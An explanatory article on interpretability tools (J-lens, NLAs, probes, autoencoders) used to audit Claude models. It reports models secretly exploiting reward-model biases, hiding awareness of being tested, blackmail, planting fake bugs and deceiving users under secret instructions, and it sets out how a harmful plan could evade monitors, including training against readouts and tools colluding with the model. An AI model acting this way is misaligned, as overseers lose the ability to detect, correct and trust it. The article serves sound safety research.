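Nanda was much more impressed by a test on a model from Marks and colleagues. The model had been taught that the systems that score AI answers have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained to exploit these biases secretly. The J-lens returned "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". It returned neither word for a normal model, and the logit lens missed both words in the trained one. Many researchers had taken a while to discover this objective by other means. Nanda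 cautions that such training can keep one narrow subject present in a model's activations all the time, so the same method may not work as well on a fault that arises naturally.

### Unstated awareness of evaluation

In the blackmail scenario, Claude usually wrote that it was in a test. To look for cases where it suspected a test but didn't write that it did, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. Another model judged whether each of the NLA's descriptions showed that Claude believed it was being evaluated. They counted a response as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed this belief.

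By this measure, Claude was aware of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test. In ordinary use of Claude's coding tool, the figure was 4% (two of 50 conversations), and both conversations were about designing evaluations.

The researchers could not observe whether Claude really believed it was being tested, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the activations towards a sense of being tested and fell when they steered them the other way. When they rewrote test questions to sound like requests from real users, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried, although some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

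Comparisons between the percentages are more informative than the percentages alone. If the NLA wrongly indicated a test at one token in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware, because 50 tokens are checked in each response and one is enough to count it. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than Claude stated openly, since 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

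Gurnee and colleagues then tried a much cheaper measure based on the J-lens:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The score was compared with the NLA's verdicts at the start of Claude's turns in Anthropic's audits. When a position the NLA had flagged is paired with one it had not, the flagged position has the higher score 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

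That is a good result for two words, but awareness was rare in this material. The NLA had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If an alarm based on the score caught 80% of the flagged positions and went off at 25% of the others, it would find 158 of the 198 but also go off at more than 23,000 others. Some of those might be cases the NLA missed, but a person could not check them all.

The words are also ambiguous. "Fictional" often appears when Claude plays a character, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues suggest having another model read the context and throw out such cases.

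### Training on what a model would say if interrupted

The audits read what is in the J-space, but developers could also try to change it. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if Claude thinks with concepts it could put into words, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. They call their test of this idea counterfactual reflection training.

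Researchers let Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and cut each one off partway. Then they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get an answer, they showed Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones in its own words. They removed the principles from the finished examples and trained Haiku only on the answers. The training included no examples of Haiku acting better. In one example, Haiku had disabled part of a program to silence a failing test, and in its answer it called this deceptive.

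The researchers then tested Haiku without interrupting it. In 27 long transcripts, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one, and Haiku had to write a progress report. In 100 shorter role-plays, Haiku had secret instructions to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to increase a lawyer's fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 (admitting the fabrication, or refusing and revealing the instructions) to 1 (fully going along with the deception).

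| | Fabricated bugs, before training | After training | Role-plays, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activations | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Ethics-related words deleted | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, the J-lens returned words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often while Haiku read these prompts. The lower row of the table shows the results after the researchers deleted 176 such words for the fabricated bugs and 63 for the role-plays.

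With the fabricated bugs, deleting the words removed nearly all of the improvement, shrinking the gap between the trained and untrained models from 0.18 to 0.03. In the role-plays, the deletion made both models more deceptive, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. So most of the benefit there came from something else, possibly words missing from the researchers' list or changes that the J-lens cannot detect.

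This is some of the best evidence that the concepts Claude would report can also guide what it does without being asked. But the untrained model is a weak control because it probably had few of these words active when it read about the planted bugs, so deleting them could hardly affect it. A stronger control would delete 176 equally active but unrelated words from the trained model. The deletion could also have limited what Haiku could write, since admitting a fabrication may require words like "honest". Nanda suspects the same problem in the blackmail test.

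Nanda thought the method was very cool but not much evidence for the theory behind it, because several other theories would also predict that a model trained to write about honesty becomes more honest. The deletion experiment partly answers his objection, at least for the fabricated bugs, because it links the improvement to particular words.

### How a harmful plan could escape

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. They warn that a model could practise a harmful behaviour until it no longer needs the words, much as Claude can write Spanish without using the word "Spanish".

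The cheating model offers a partial test of this. Practice at cheating made words like "fake" and "trick" stronger in its activations. Safety training then weakened them, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on coding tasks as an agent. The first result is reassuring, but the second shows that a weaker signal from such words doesn't prove a model has improved. Neither result shows what would happen after much longer practice.

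Another risk is that no single token names the plan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this among the J-lens's main limitations. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens could return only "black", but the template lens returned "blackmail". The oracle lens, which produces phrases, returned "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". Longer descriptions can recover more of a plan, but they also leave more room for the tool to describe a plan the model doesn't have.

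Readouts can be misleading even when they are accurate. In the experiments where Claude copied a sentence while thinking about something else, just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials. Telling Claude not to think about the concept hardly reduced how often this happened. A monitor that looked for "bomb" would presumably flag a history lesson that mentions bombs, and perhaps an instruction never to discuss them.

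Auditors who use NLAs also have to consider whether the NLA itself is honest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA might describe a dishonest model honestly, because it is rewarded in training for capturing the activation, not for protecting the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of ways to detect sabotage and lies, raises the concern that an activation oracle might collude with the model it examines because the two share so much. The same concern applies to an NLA, since it starts as a copy of the model.

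Developers might also train a model until its readouts show nothing concerning, which could change the readouts without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the J-lens measures a concept as the first number in an activation, but later layers use the sum of the first two numbers. An activation of (3, 0) gives a readout of 3. Training that penalises the readout could change the activation to (0, 3). The readout would drop to zero, but the sum, and therefore the behaviour, would stay the same.

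Reflection training trains Claude on written answers and uses the J-lens only to examine the result, so it does not create this pressure directly. But it shows that training can fill the J-space with words like "honest", so their presence alone is weak evidence of honesty. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) discusses the problem of evading the J-lens and training against it.

### Monitors that do not need words

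A probe can avoid some of these problems because it needs only examples with and without some property, such as lying, not a name for it. The property could be a mixture of things that no word describes. But researchers need to know what they are looking for, and the model may not use what a probe finds, as with the carries in Olmo.

In *Telling FIBS*, the researchers remove the model's chain of thought, ask "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer "Yes". This answer is another lie if the model lied earlier, so a probe checks the activations for signs of lying. For models with hidden goals, they compare the probe with an activation oracle given the same material. They caution that an oracle is far more flexible, so the comparison is not like for like. They do not use oracles elsewhere, partly because oracles cost much more.

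A sparse autoencoder does not need examples of a particular fault, but people or other models have to interpret its features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) combines the two approaches by testing whether probes for deception work better on these features than on the original activations. The idea is that an activation packs many concepts into the same numbers, and separating the concepts first might make deception easier to spot.

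| Tool | What researchers need first | What it returns | Cost of each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | A sample of ordinary text | A ranked list of tokens | One matrix multiplication per layer, plus the usual last steps |
| NLA | Two more models and long training | Several sentences | About 500 tokens of writing |
| Probe | Examples with and without the property | A score for one property | Very low |
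| Sparse autoencoder | A large training run | The strengths of many features | Low, but the features need interpreting |

Words can help researchers interpret a feature. One of Claude's features responded to passages about neutron capture and the expansion of the universe. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the feature itself, it returned "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", apparently because Claude took the passages to be made up. From the passages alone, a researcher might have labelled the feature "technical writing". The feature was also active in the blackmail scenario. Claude called the scenario a test in 28 of 50 runs, but in only 10 of 50 when the researchers suppressed the feature.

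Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders in a full audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 whose secret objective was to exploit biases in the scoring system. An AI agent questioned the model and wrote a report, which counted as a success only if it identified the cause of the model's strange behaviour. With an NLA, the agent could succeed without access to the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected chocolate to the other biases.

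Wordless features are not necessarily worse in general. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on general text that did not mention the biases, and in earlier work agents had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training text did mention them. The NLA, by contrast, started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the biases. Its success also depended on which layer it read. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases, but not the scoring system behind them.

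Gurnee and colleagues tested all three kinds of readout on six transcripts from Opus 4.6, giving an AI investigator 18 claims about what Claude had been thinking. The J-lens did somewhat better than the autoencoder and about as well as the NLA on four of the six transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 for the NLA. But the correct answers came from an earlier study that used the NLA, which gave the NLA a large advantage.

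### Using a readout as a lead

The tools need different amounts of computation, which suggests using them at different stages. A developer could run the J-lens or a probe on everything a model does, but not an NLA. An NLA would produce about five million tokens of descriptions for a 10,000-token transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical to read in full with an NLA.

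Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting explanations, and less so for confirming them. He would treat a sign of unstated awareness as moderate evidence that the model has it, and he wants more data on false alarms. But he considers tools like this very useful as a backup to chain-of-thought monitoring.

One transcript on which the J-lens did badly shows how an auditor can follow up such a lead. A user wrote in English to an early version of Opus 4.6 about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA indicated that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", while the J-lens found nothing specifically Russian at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then suspected the training data and found in it prompts that someone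 had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.
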